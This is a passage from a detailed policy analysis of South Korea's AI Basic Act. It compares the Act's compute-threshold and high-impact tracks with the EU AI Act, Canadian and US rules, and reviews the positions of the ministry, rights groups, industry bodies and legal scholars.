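Self-driving cars are on this list, but they are also the ministry's main example of AI that is high-impact today. If their makers comply with the law on self-driving cars, Article 34 may add little to what they already do. The operator duties may therefore apply in full to few systems for now.

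The exemptions don't cover hiring, lending or education. South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (2026), introduced updated AI guidelines for the sector in June, but following them would not exempt a loan-screening product from Article 34.

### Where the two tracks meet

The two tracks differ in what triggers them and in who has the duties.

| | Compute track | High-impact track |
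|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations of training compute, plus the technology and impact tests | Use in a listed field, plus a significant effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights |
| Object | A very large AI system, whatever its field | An AI system of any size in a particular use |
| Who has the duties | The developer, or a company that substantially modifies the system | Developers and companies offering products or services that use the AI |
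| Duties | Manage risks, respond to incidents, send results to the Minister | Take five measures, publish their main points, endeavour to assess the impact on rights |
| Who decides whether it applies | The developer, with no procedure for confirmation | The operator, which may ask the ministry to confirm |

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the model also meets the technology and impact tests. A software company builds a loan-screening product on the model and sells it to a bank, which uses it for mortgage applications.

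Article 32 applies to the developer before any bank is involved. The developer must look for risks such as bias and misuse, but it may not know that anyone will use the model for mortgages and would have no particular reason to test how the model treats mortgage applicants.

The software company has to consider that. Its product is in a listed field, and a wrong refusal could cause someone to lose a home. If the bank usually follows the product's recommendations, it is hard to argue that the effect is insignificant. Edaily's *AI가 내 주담대 심사한다면…어디까지 맡겨도 될까* (2026) reports a proposal to regulate mortgage AI based on how much it influences the actual decision, not just on whether a person approves the result. The ministry's guideline on loans already takes a similar approach.

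Under the operator-duty guideline, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system becomes the developer of that system. Unlike the reseller of the ranking tool, it has significantly changed what the AI is for, so it can't count the model developer's work as its own and has to take all five measures itself. Because it has integrated the model with high-impact AI, it may also come under Article 32 and so have both sets of duties, even though it hasn't trained a model.

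Some of those duties would be hard to carry out. The company must explain the main criteria behind each result and outline the training data, but the model's developer chose the data and may not want to describe it. Article 34 requires explanations only as far as technically feasible. The company could argue that it can't explain what it doesn't know, though the developer's commercial secrecy isn't really a technical obstacle.

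On the ministry's reading, the bank is a user and has no duties under either track. If it instead built the loan-screening tool itself for its own staff, the mortgage applicants would be in the same position, and there might be nobody to carry out the duties of the high-impact track. The ministry's guideline does not treat companies that use AI internally for their own business as operators.

Park points out that the ministry's guidelines leave open whether the developer of the general-purpose model also has duties under Article 34. The rule on building a model into a high-impact system settles the software company's position, but it does not expressly release the developer.

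The definition in Article 2(4) favours the model's developer, because it covers AI systems used in a listed field, and a general-purpose model is in no such field until someone uses it in one. But the developer provides the AI that the loan product runs on, and the ministry gives developers tasks that continue after release, including monitoring. According to Park, BSA asked the ministry in 2025 to apply the high-impact duties to systems, not models. That would free the model's developer from those duties, but the software company would still need information that only the developer has.

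Anyone can download and run an open model, so even a willing developer may not know whom to inform. Park considers the duty to pass information to downstream companies hard to carry out in such cases. Under the operator-duty guideline, companies using open models can instead rely on the published documentation, test the model by comparing its inputs and outputs, and correct problems with filters or further training. Testing might reveal that a loan model rejects too many applicants from one region, but finding out why would be much harder.

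A general-purpose model can also affect a loan decision without anyone building a product. A loan officer could paste an application into a public chatbot and ask whether the bank should lend. For that applicant, the chatbot may serve the same function as the loan-screening product. According to BKL's summary of the draft guideline, operators have to consider both a system's intended purpose and the context in which people use it. These two factors suggest different answers about whether the chatbot is high-impact, because its provider never intended it for lending but the loan officer uses it that way.

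This is still unclear after ten months of practice. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported in November that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, finds it uncertain who has to carry out which duties and for which AI. Kang also sees too little provision for deciding liability and compensating victims in accidents where an AI acts by itself.

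## What was taken from the European Union and the United States

The high-impact category comes mainly from the EU AI Act, and the figure of 10^26 operations comes from the United States. The ministry has named its foreign sources for the compute figure and for the guideline on operator duties. For most of the rest, the best evidence of borrowing is the account of someone who took part in the debate, and for a few provisions the only evidence is that the texts are similar.

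The ministry's leadership asked Park, the participant, for advice in 2021, just after the European Commission published its proposal for the EU AI Act, and he advised against following it. Members of the National Assembly introduced the first Korean bill about ten weeks after the proposal. Park writes that Seoul modelled the Act on the EU's and made it less strict. He lost that argument and has criticised the result ever since, so his view of the ministry's motives deserves more caution than his account of which texts it used.

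Choi, who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, makes a milder claim in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025). He writes that the Act's concepts and duties refer to international discussions, including the EU AI Act. He notes that the Korean Act's definition of an AI system is close to those of both the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes South Korea. The EU took much of its definition from the OECD, so the similarity doesn't show which of the two the Korean drafters used.

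Choi also writes that the Act refers to an American model based on private-sector autonomy. Yang Seung-yeop, writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs in 2025, similarly calls the Act a mixture of a European type that stresses fundamental rights and an American type that promotes industry. These labels are too general to show where a particular provision came from. The US had no general federal AI statute to copy, and the relevant American texts are an executive order, two California bills and a voluntary risk management framework.

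### The ten fields beside Annex III

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws. It can also be high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, which has eight areas. The table lists those areas, as they appear in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, next to the nearest Korean fields.

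| Annex III of the EU AI Act | Nearest field in the Korean Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | Korea has no entry for biometrics outside criminal cases |
| Critical infrastructure | Energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport | Korea lists each sector and gives nuclear facilities their own entry |
| Education and vocational training | Pupil assessment | The Korean entry stops at secondary school |
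| Employment and management of workers | Hiring, as an example of judgments about rights and obligations | Korea doesn't name promotion, dismissal or monitoring |
| Essential private and public services | Loans, health care, decisions by public bodies | The EU also names life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Biometric data in criminal investigations or arrests | The EU also covers uses such as judging the reliability of evidence |
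| Migration, asylum and border control | None | Some uses might count as decisions by public bodies |
| Justice and democratic processes | None | Some uses might count as decisions by public bodies |

Medical devices have their own entry in the Korean list. In the EU, they usually become high-risk through the product route instead.

Six of the eight EU areas have some Korean counterpart, but this is weak evidence of borrowing because any government worried about AI would probably think of hiring, credit and power stations. The general test is better evidence. The EU test concerns harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, the Korean test concerns life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and both laws combine the test with a list of uses. Together with the accounts of Park and Choi, this similarity makes a strong case for a European origin, even though the Korean drafters defined many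 of the individual fields by reference to Korean statutes.

The gaps for migration and justice may be smaller than they look, since immigration offices and courts are public bodies. But the translations differ on whom a public body's decision must affect. The Future of Privacy Forum translates the term as "the public", Park as "nationals" and another translator as "citizens". If the law covers only nationals or citizens, software that helps to decide asylum claims might fall outside the field, because it affects foreigners.

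The two laws also differ in how a system in a listed field can fall outside the category. Korean operators weigh factors such as severity and frequency. The EU law lists specific exceptions in Article 6(3), including one for a system that only improves the result of work a person has already finished. A tool that corrects typing errors in a job application would probably qualify. The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them.

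A tool that ranks job applicants would be high-risk in the EU even if a recruiter read every application, whereas the Korean ministry's guideline covers only fully automated hiring.

Article 33 of the Korean Act lets operators ask the government whether a system is high-impact, a provision with no close European equivalent. In November 2025, the ministry planned to answer within 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30. An EU provider that decides its listed system is not high-risk must instead document its reasoning and register the system.

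### What Korea dropped and softened

The clearest omission is the EU's list of banned practices. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits eight:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases
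- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to infer certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces

Most of the EU AI Act's eight bans have exceptions or conditions. The ban on predicting crime, for example, applies to predictions based only on profiling or personality traits. The Korean Act has no equivalent bans, although Korean civic groups lobbied for some, according to Park. Some of these practices may break other Korean laws, such as those on personal data. Others might be high-impact AI, which the Act allows subject to its duties.

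The Korean drafters also dropped the EU's separate duties for each party in the supply chain. Choi considers this a significant difference between the two laws. The EU AI Act distinguishes, among others:

- providers, which develop a system and put it on the market
- distributors, which pass it on
- deployers, which use it in their work

In the EU, the developer of the hiring software in Park's example has the most duties. The reseller mainly has to check that the product has the right marking and paperwork. The hiring company must monitor how the software works, tell applicants about it and arrange for people to oversee it.

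The Korean Act imposes its duties on AI business operators in general. The ministry later divided these duties in a way that restores part of the European arrangement, but not the deployer's role, because the hiring company counts as a user. Park argues that the drafters probably meant the second type of operator to be a deployer, since they were following the EU AI Act.

The Korean duties also cover less. Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act require risk management, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 34 of the Korean Act has clear counterparts for risk management, human oversight and documentation, and its explanation plan covers some of what EU providers must tell deployers. It has no separate items for data quality, logging or cybersecurity. The ministry's non-binding guideline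 covers some of what is missing by recommending that operators manage their data and test their systems.

South Korea also adopted a weaker version of the EU's impact assessment duty. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Korean operators only have to endeavour to do so. Their incentive is priority in public procurement, which the Future of Privacy Forum regards as a relatively novel substitute for an obligation.

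Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won. The EU's maximum for breaches of its high-risk duties is 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The fixed sum is more than 700 times the Korean maximum, and for most large companies the percentage would be higher. The EU's highest fine is 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, but it is for banned practices, a category Korea doesn't have.

The Korean rules are broader than the EU's on advance notice. Park points out that Article 31 requires it for any product or service that uses high-impact or generative AI, while the EU mostly limits it to systems that deal directly with people, and to high-risk systems that employers use at work or that help make decisions about individuals. The draft Decree narrowed the duty by excusing operators where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

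Korea's duties for high-impact AI have also applied since January 2026, before the EU's duties for high-risk systems, on which they are based. The EU duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month. Korean operators will therefore have had their duties for almost two years before they can look to European enforcement for guidance on what similar duties require.

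### From "high-risk" to "high-impact"

Until late 2024 the Korean bills used the EU's term, "high-risk AI". The National Assembly's science committee changed it to "high-impact AI" when it merged the bills that November. Park traces the term to Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, and says the Canadian proposal seriously influenced the Korean legislation. This is a participant's account, and the texts support it. Sun Gyoo Kang's (2025) commentary on the duties the Act places on businesses compares the definition of high-impact AI with both the Canadian bill and the EU AI Act.

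The Canadian bill was mainly about "high-impact systems" but at first left their definition to later regulations, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*. On 28 November 2023 the responsible minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to define them. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a schedule would set out the high-impact class and that the government could update the schedule by regulation, according to openparliament.ca. The witness added that the amendments had no list of unacceptable uses like the EU's.

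Like the Canadian bill, the Korean Act has a list that the government can extend and contains no bans. Korea may have borrowed this from Canada too, but the evidence is weak, because the European Commission can also amend Annex III, and a legislature that wants to promote an industry needs no foreign example to leave out bans. Korea clearly did not follow the Canadian bill on government bodies, which Kang notes the bill exempted and the Korean Act covers.

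The Korean Act uses a Canadian term, but Canada never enacted its own version. The Canadian bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session, eleven days after South Korea's National Assembly passed the Korean Act.

In principle, "risk" and "impact" could lead to different tests. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The terminology of AI regulation* contrasts the EU AI Act, which uses risk to decide which safety requirements apply, with the Canadian bill, which starts from harm. Risk usually combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, so a test of impact alone might cover a system that could do severe damage but is very unlikely to.

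Korea didn't adopt such a test. Its definition of high-impact AI still includes systems that pose a "risk" to life, physical safety or fundamental rights, and the ministry tells operators to consider how often a harm arises as well as how severe it is. The renaming seems to have changed little besides the label. Park gives no reason for it. One guess is that the committee wanted a less alarming word for a law meant to promote the industry.

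### The NIST framework in the operator duties

The evidence is better for an American contribution to the high-impact track. The ministry's guideline on operator duties lists three sources: the EU AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an earlier guideline on trustworthy AI from Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association.

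NIST published its voluntary framework in January 2023. It has four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out the context and what could go wrong, "measure" means analysing the risks, and "manage" means acting on them. The risk management plan in the Korean guideline has similar parts. An operator sets up a responsible organisation, identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, deals with them and then improves the plan.

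Park finds that the Korean items on risk management correspond reasonably well to the NIST framework. The items on explanation and user protection differ from it substantially, mainly because they protect users, while the NIST framework covers harm to people, organisations and the environment in general.

The framework also has a different legal role in Korea. Companies in the US can ignore it without breaking any federal AI law, whereas in Korea its steps are part of the ministry's advice on how to carry out a binding duty.

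### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release of 12 November, says that the ministry chose the compute threshold in view of progress in AI technology and regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard". A note attached to the release adds that the EU uses 10^25 and California 10^26.

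The release doesn't say which American rule the ministry meant by the US standard. Three used the figure.

| Rule | Figure | Status | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Triggers a duty to report to the federal government |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Would have helped to define which models the law covered at first |
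| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Helps to define which models the law covers |
| Article 51 of the EU AI Act | 10^25 | Has applied since August 2025 | Creates a presumption of "high-impact capabilities" |
| Article 24 of Korea's Decree | 10^26 | In force since 22 January 2026 | Is one of three necessary conditions |

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of rules and treaty proposals, the order required developers to report to the government if they trained models with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day before South Korea promulgated its Act. No federal rule with that figure was in force when the ministry published a threshold.

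SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have gone further than the order by requiring developers to take safety measures, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a lighter successor that relies more on developers publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

The ministry cited SB 53 in a note attached to its release. Its drafts already contained the 10^26 threshold on 17 September 2025, twelve days before Newsom signed SB 53, so the enacted law can't have been the source. The ministry may have been following the bill, or it may have taken the number from the executive order or SB 1047 and later cited SB 53 because it was the only one of the three that had not been vetoed or revoked. In any case, the number came from the United States, though by late 2025 the "U.S. standard"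 was California law.

The EU AI Act has included a compute threshold, in Article 51, since it became law in 2024, although some press coverage has said it has none. Korea's threshold is ten times as high as the EU's, so reports that Korea copied the EU's number are also wrong. The ministry cited the American figure as its example and noted that the EU's was lower.

The release may also have helped spread a third mistake. The main text of the unofficial English version gives the threshold as operations "per second", although the attached summary correctly gives it as a total.

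The origin of the duties in Article 32 is less clear than that of the compute threshold. Park writes that the article follows the Bletchley and Seoul Declarations, which governments adopted at AI safety summits in 2023 and 2024, and that it was partly inspired by SB 1047. Neither declaration sets a compute threshold. Kang independently noticed that Article 32 and SB 1047 were similar in scope. But the EU also requires developers of models above its threshold to assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents, so the duties could have come from either the EU or the United States.

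The wording of Article 32 looks closer to the EU AI Act's than to the American executive order's. Article 32 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation for learning", Article 51 of the EU act to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", and the executive order to a "quantity of computing power". This is only a resemblance, and partly one between translations, but it suggests that the drafters took the phrase from the EU act and left the number to the ministry, which adopted the American figure a year later.

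### A necessary condition in Korea, a presumption in the EU

In Korea, compute is one of three conditions an AI system must meet to count as high-performance, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes the category as tied only "in part" to 10^26 operations.

In the EU, by contrast, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk under Article 51 of the AI Act if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties for systemic-risk models apply.

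The Commission may still designate a model below the figure as covered if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and the number of people and businesses using it.

The following examples show the difference. The second and third are the language models whose training compute was calculated in the compute track section.

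| Model | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| An exceptionally capable general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations | Not presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can designate it | Outside Article 32 |
| A general-purpose model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations | Presumed to be covered, though the provider can object | Outside Article 32 |
| A leading general assistant trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and used by millions | Presumed to be covered, though the provider can object | Very likely covered |
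| A weather-forecasting model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Probably outside, because it isn't general-purpose | Covered if it meets the technology and impact tests |

The last row shows the only case where the Korean rule may reach further. Park notes that the Decree applies to AI systems in general, unlike California's SB 53 and Article 51.

The ministry hasn't named a foreign source for the technology and impact tests, but they resemble two definitions in the EU AI Act. The EU act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to the Korean requirement of cutting-edge technology. Its definition of systemic risk involves a significant impact because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as safety and fundamental rights, which is close to the Korean requirement of a widespread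 and significant impact. The EU act uses compute as an indicator of these properties. If the ministry did borrow these ideas, it made them conditions that a system must meet in addition to the compute threshold.

The ministry seems to have planned this by November 2025. The summary attached to its release says, in awkward English, that risk factors based on technological progress and risk level would be added for systems that meet the compute threshold. The extra tests were therefore probably in the draft Decree by the formal consultation, earlier than the law firms' accounts of that draft suggest.

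An EU provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission and persuade it that the model is safe enough to leave out. A Korean developer above 10^26 has no duty to tell the ministry if it thinks its system does not meet one of the other two tests, so the ministry might learn of that decision only by opening an investigation.

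## Four views of the two-track design

On 17 April 2025, three months after the government promulgated the Act, fourteen members of the National Assembly introduced a bill to delay it for three years. They included Hwang Jeonga, one of the few former scientists on the committee that handles AI legislation. According to Park, legal scholars had found errors in the Act by then, other governments were moving towards lighter rules, and people feared that early enforcement would confuse the market.

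The ministry and the National Human Rights Commission, a state advisory body, described the proposal as a delay to the Act's regulatory provisions, so the parts that promote the AI industry would presumably have started on time. On 2 July the ministry denied reports that it had decided on a delay. On 1 September the Commission objected to a delay. The bill failed to win support in committee, and companies that wanted more time got the grace period for fines and investigations instead.

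A delay would have changed only when the duties began. The ministry, rights groups, industry bodies and a group of legal scholars hold four different positions on what the duties should be, although some of their demands overlap.

### The ministry: a light law that is ready early

The ministry defends the Act as "minimum necessary regulation". The minister promised minimum regulation in April 2025, according to the International Trade Administration, and the policy continued after the change of government that June. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported the phrase in September, when the ministry presented its first draft of the Decree and its plan to guide companies before fining them.

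On this view, it is acceptable that hardly any AI besides Level 4 cars counts as high-impact today, because the ministry wrote the rules for future risks. It can add a field by amending the Decree, which is much faster than passing a statute. The Assembly took three and a half years to pass the Act after members introduced the first bill, while the Decree went from first draft to the President's signature in less than five months.

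An early law may also prevent a worse one later. Park notes that the Korean public and media tend to condemn the government after a serious accident if there is no law to punish those responsible. A legislature that wrote AI rules in the weeks after a fatal accident would probably make them harsher and less carefully thought out than the present ones.

The ministry expects more from guidance than from punishment. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, quotes ministry documents describing the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". For companies, this is close to what Hwang's bill offered, except that the duties already bind them. Companies therefore have a reason to learn what the duties are, and the ministry can find out which ones don't work.

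Park reports that ministry officials have hinted informally that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promoting AI, and accepted the regulatory parts because civic groups and progressive legislators would not have supported the law without them. He also thinks the ministry chose a law covering every industry to take authority from other agencies. Its AI division grew out of a telecommunications regulator that had already extended its powers to internet services and digital platforms.

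These two explanations are only partly compatible. The ministry's narrow interpretation of its own rules is easier to explain if it never wanted them than if it was seeking power.

The ministry got nearly everything it wanted. The Act started on time, the list of fields stayed at ten, and there have been no fines. Its one clear defeat came earlier, when the Assembly dropped the principle of "allow first, regulate later".

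### Rights groups: a law that covers almost nothing

Four organisations lead the criticism from the other side:

- Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers
- the Institute for Digital Rights
- the Digital Justice Network
- People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD)

They want a law closer to the EU's, with bans on certain AI practices, because they consider bans essential to fully protecting fundamental rights. In a joint statement on 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, they accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights and called for work to begin on correcting it.

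The lack of bans would matter if, for example, an employer installed software that infers its employees' emotions from their faces. The EU bans this at work except for medical or safety reasons. The Korean Act doesn't ban it, and the software may not be high-impact either, because the biometric field covers only criminal cases. If the employer used the results to choose whom to dismiss, the software might fall under the field of judgments about rights and obligations, but the ministry's guideline on that field, as Park summarises it, covers only hiring and loans. Even if the software counted as high-impact, its supplier would owe most of its duties to the employer and few to the employees. The employees would have to rely on other laws, such as those on personal data.

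Others also conclude that the law covers little. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported a debate in which critics called the draft Decree "effectively unregulated". Min, a privacy lawyer who doesn't speak for the four groups, argues that the draft made the Act's regulatory functions largely symbolic. The ministry had the power to add high-impact fields but chose not to. It set the compute threshold at ten times the EU's and limited the duty to appoint a domestic representative to the largest foreign companies.

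Min overstates the exemption for companies that use another firm's AI. Min writes that the draft exempted such a company from taking any measures of its own once the developer had met its obligations, but the final Decree still requires the company to arrange human oversight and keep its own records.

Min also looks for a solution in the Personal Information Protection Act and the agency that enforces it. That might help with the emotion software, which processes data about identifiable people, but it would do less about a control system that fails in a water-treatment plant.

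The four groups have also criticised how the Ministry of Science and ICT wrote the rules. In September 2025, a week after the ministry released its draft notices and guidelines, they called for "genuine and meaningful" public consultation. The ministry later invited comments on the Decree, notices and guidelines until 21 January 2026. The President signed the Decree that same day, so comments sent in the last few days could hardly have changed it, though they could still have influenced later versions of the guidelines.

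The National Human Rights Commission has mostly agreed with the groups. It has made three recommendations since 2023:

| Date | Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Speaker of the National Assembly | Delete "allow first, regulate later" and add a human rights impact assessment |
| September 2025 | Speaker of the National Assembly | Do not rush into postponing the regulatory provisions |
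| December 2025 | The ministry | Improve the draft Decree to protect human dignity and other rights |

In its second recommendation, the Commission supported keeping to the Act's timetable even though it considered the law too weak. A three-year delay would have left people without even the Act's limited protections until 2029, and given companies three more years to argue for removing them.

Rights groups have had more influence than the final text suggests. The "allow first" principle is gone, and if Park is right about the officials' hints, the Act might have had no regulatory provisions without pressure from civic groups. The Commission got its impact assessment, but the Act only requires companies to endeavour to carry one out, and neither the groups nor the Commission obtained any bans.

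### Industry: a blunt trigger and vague fields

Korean companies began complaining as soon as the Act passed. Five days after the vote, a research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper called "Promotion Laws That Block Industry", according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. Park writes that large Korean platforms such as Naver and Kakao support the provisions that promote AI but worry about the ones that regulate it.

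The more immediate problem for small companies was preparing for the Act. On 3 December 2025 Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports startups, published a survey of 101 AI startups. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* reports that only 2% had a plan and were preparing. Another 48.5% did not know what was in the Act and had not prepared, and the same share knew about it but had not done enough.

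The startups also named the provisions that would restrict them most:

| Provision | Share of startups |
|---|---|
| Certification of reliability and safety | 27.7% |
| Transparency about datasets | 23.8% |
| Designating, registering and verifying high-risk AI | 17.8% |
| Labelling generative AI output | 15.8% |

Some of these answers refer to requirements that aren't in the Act. It encourages companies to have high-impact AI certified but doesn't require it, and it has no register of high-impact systems, although the EU has one for high-risk systems. Either the questionnaire was inaccurate or many of the startups had misunderstood the Act. If they had misunderstood it, the survey is better evidence that the rules were unclear than that they were burdensome. Startup Alliance also interpreted it this way. The companies most often complained of unclear standards, such as what counts as generative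 or high-impact AI.

The 2% figure also doesn't measure how much preparation the startups needed. A startup that offers an image generator may only have to notify its users and label its output, while one that sells medical software may need a full set of plans and records.

Startup Alliance surveyed 101 AI startups online about government AI policy between 10 and 19 September 2025. It isn't clear whether the December figures came from the same survey. If they did, many of the companies answered before the ministry released its draft guidelines on 17 September, so they could not yet have known the details.

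Startup Alliance asked the ministry for concrete criteria and realistic procedures for high-impact AI, and for labelling rules that vary with the type of media and the risk. It also warned that small fines and postponed investigations would not remove the regulatory risk. This warning directly challenges the ministry's case for guidance before punishment. A startup that wants to sell to a hospital or a bank may have to show that it complies with the law even if the ministry is not issuing fines.

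The complaint has continued since the Act took effect. In *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* (Asia Business Daily, January 2026), an industry official said that companies without in-house lawyers were busy visiting law firms. In an April paper, Startup Alliance wrote that the industry broadly accepts the Act's aims but still finds its scope and the division of responsibility unclear. Money Today (2026) reported that the Act was still among the issues Startup Alliance compiled for National Assembly committees in September.

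Foreign companies have objected more to the compute track. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, conceded in its comments on the September 2025 draft of the Decree that the safety duties were "not onerous" and matched what companies already did voluntarily. But it rejected the compute threshold that triggers them, arguing that developers are learning to build more capable models with less computation, so any fixed figure will miss dangerous systems and soon be out of date.

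CCIA added that the compute threshold would mostly burden American developers and spare their Korean and Chinese competitors. It suggested this could breach South Korea's World Trade Organization commitments and its trade agreement with the United States. The threshold is the same for every developer, so this argument depends on whose models exceed it. Park writes that the government has considered American companies' views carefully because of the alliance and possible trade disputes.

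CCIA wanted the ministry to abandon compute and judge systems by their capabilities, but it didn't explain how to measure them. Its own proposed wording for the Decree kept 10^26 as a fallback, with several changes:

- The duties would apply to base models, not to AI systems or fine-tuned versions.
- The Decree itself would contain all three tests.
- The ministry would review the figure periodically.

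The September draft left the other two tests to a ministerial notice, but CCIA thought companies should be able to find the core of the rule in the Decree itself. The ministry wrote all three tests into the final version, though it may have had other reasons.

On the high-impact track, CCIA wanted the category to cover only systems whose providers intend them for a listed field. It also asked the ministry to answer within about 15 days when a system is clearly not high-impact, and to provide a safe harbour while it considers harder cases. A company that reasonably believed its system wasn't high-impact could then launch without waiting for a decision, and would not be liable for the waiting period if the ministry later disagreed. Anyone the system harmed in the meantime would have none of the Act's protections.

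BSA, the software association, has asked for changes at every stage. It told the government in 2021 that the terms "user", "AI business operator" and "high-risk AI" needed clearer definitions. In early October 2025, BSA (2025) asked the ministry to exclude minor modifications from the transparency duties and to use the same risk factors throughout its drafts. Less than two weeks later, BSA (2025) recommended suspending the duties on businesses and amending the Act to settle what counts as high-impact AI and how developers and deployers share responsibility. In December, BSA (2025) repeated its request to suspend the duties.

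BSA also wants the high-impact duties to apply to systems and the safety duties to models. Both requests would help its members that build large models.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, would replace both tracks. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* praises the Act's national strategy and much of its industrial policy but calls its regulatory mandates blunt. ITIF would remove compute from Article 32 and have the government's AI Safety Institute test AI after release. The institute would examine models in high-impact sectors, track failures and publish its findings.

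For high-impact AI, ITIF wants rules based on performance instead of plans and paperwork. Each ministry would set measurable outcomes for AI in its own field, and the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science would design the tests. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the labour ministry might set a maximum difference between the scores of equally qualified men and women. The vendor would have to pass the test but would not have to write a risk management plan.

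A test like this would reveal more about the tool's fairness than a plan would. But someone would have to decide what "equally qualified" means, and ministries can only set outcomes for harms they know how to measure. Another problem with ITIF's approach is that the institute would begin testing large models after people had started using them, whereas Article 32 requires developers to look for risks throughout the system's life.

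ITIF recommends a grace period for fines. But it also recommends higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches, something most industry bodies have not asked for.

The main requests had the following results.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay enforcement | CCIA, ITIF | A grace period of at least one year for fines and investigations |
| Suspend the duties themselves | BSA | Not adopted |
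| Put all three safety tests in the Decree | CCIA | Adopted in Article 24 |
| Remove the compute test | CCIA, ITIF | Not adopted |
| Apply the safety duties to models | CCIA, BSA, Startup Alliance | Not adopted; BSA was still asking in August 2026 |
| Stop requiring companies to publish their main risk measures | CCIA | Not adopted; companies may leave out trade secrets |

Industry got more time and some clarity about the safety tests, but the structure of both tracks stayed the same.

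### Legal scholars and the Council: duties on the wrong parties

Park has made the most detailed case that the Act protects the wrong people and burdens the wrong companies, but he is also a participant in the dispute. He belongs to the Global Cooperation Division of the Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, and he chaired a subcommittee of the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law that drafted amendments to the Act. Its draft became the prototype for Item 34 of the Council's action plan, which makes many of the same criticisms. The Council's agreement with Park is therefore not independent support for his view. Not all legal scholars share it, and Park says the association's final proposal was vague because its members couldn't agree.

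The ministry funded Park's research, about three-quarters of it through an institute for planning and evaluating information technology research and the rest through the National Research Foundation. Park presents this funding as a sign of South Korea's commitment to free speech. Readers have little reason to suspect his criticism of the ministry because of the funding, since he had nothing obvious to gain from criticizing his funder. They have more reason to be cautious because he helped draft the alternative.

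Park thinks AI law should work like environmental law, which protects everyone a pollutant might harm, not just the people who buy the polluter's products. An AI system can likewise harm people who have no contract with its supplier. On the ministry's reading, however, the Korean Act mainly protects users such as hospitals, railway companies and nuclear plant operators, not patients, passengers and people who live near the plants.

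Park suspects this comes partly from the ministry's background in telecommunications. Phone customers need legal protection because a phone company has far more power than they do. A hospital buying diagnostic software, by contrast, can negotiate a contract and claim compensation under it if the software fails. Yet under the ministry's guideline, suppliers should make an effort to compensate users after an incident. Park considers this unnecessary for a hospital, and it does not help the patient.

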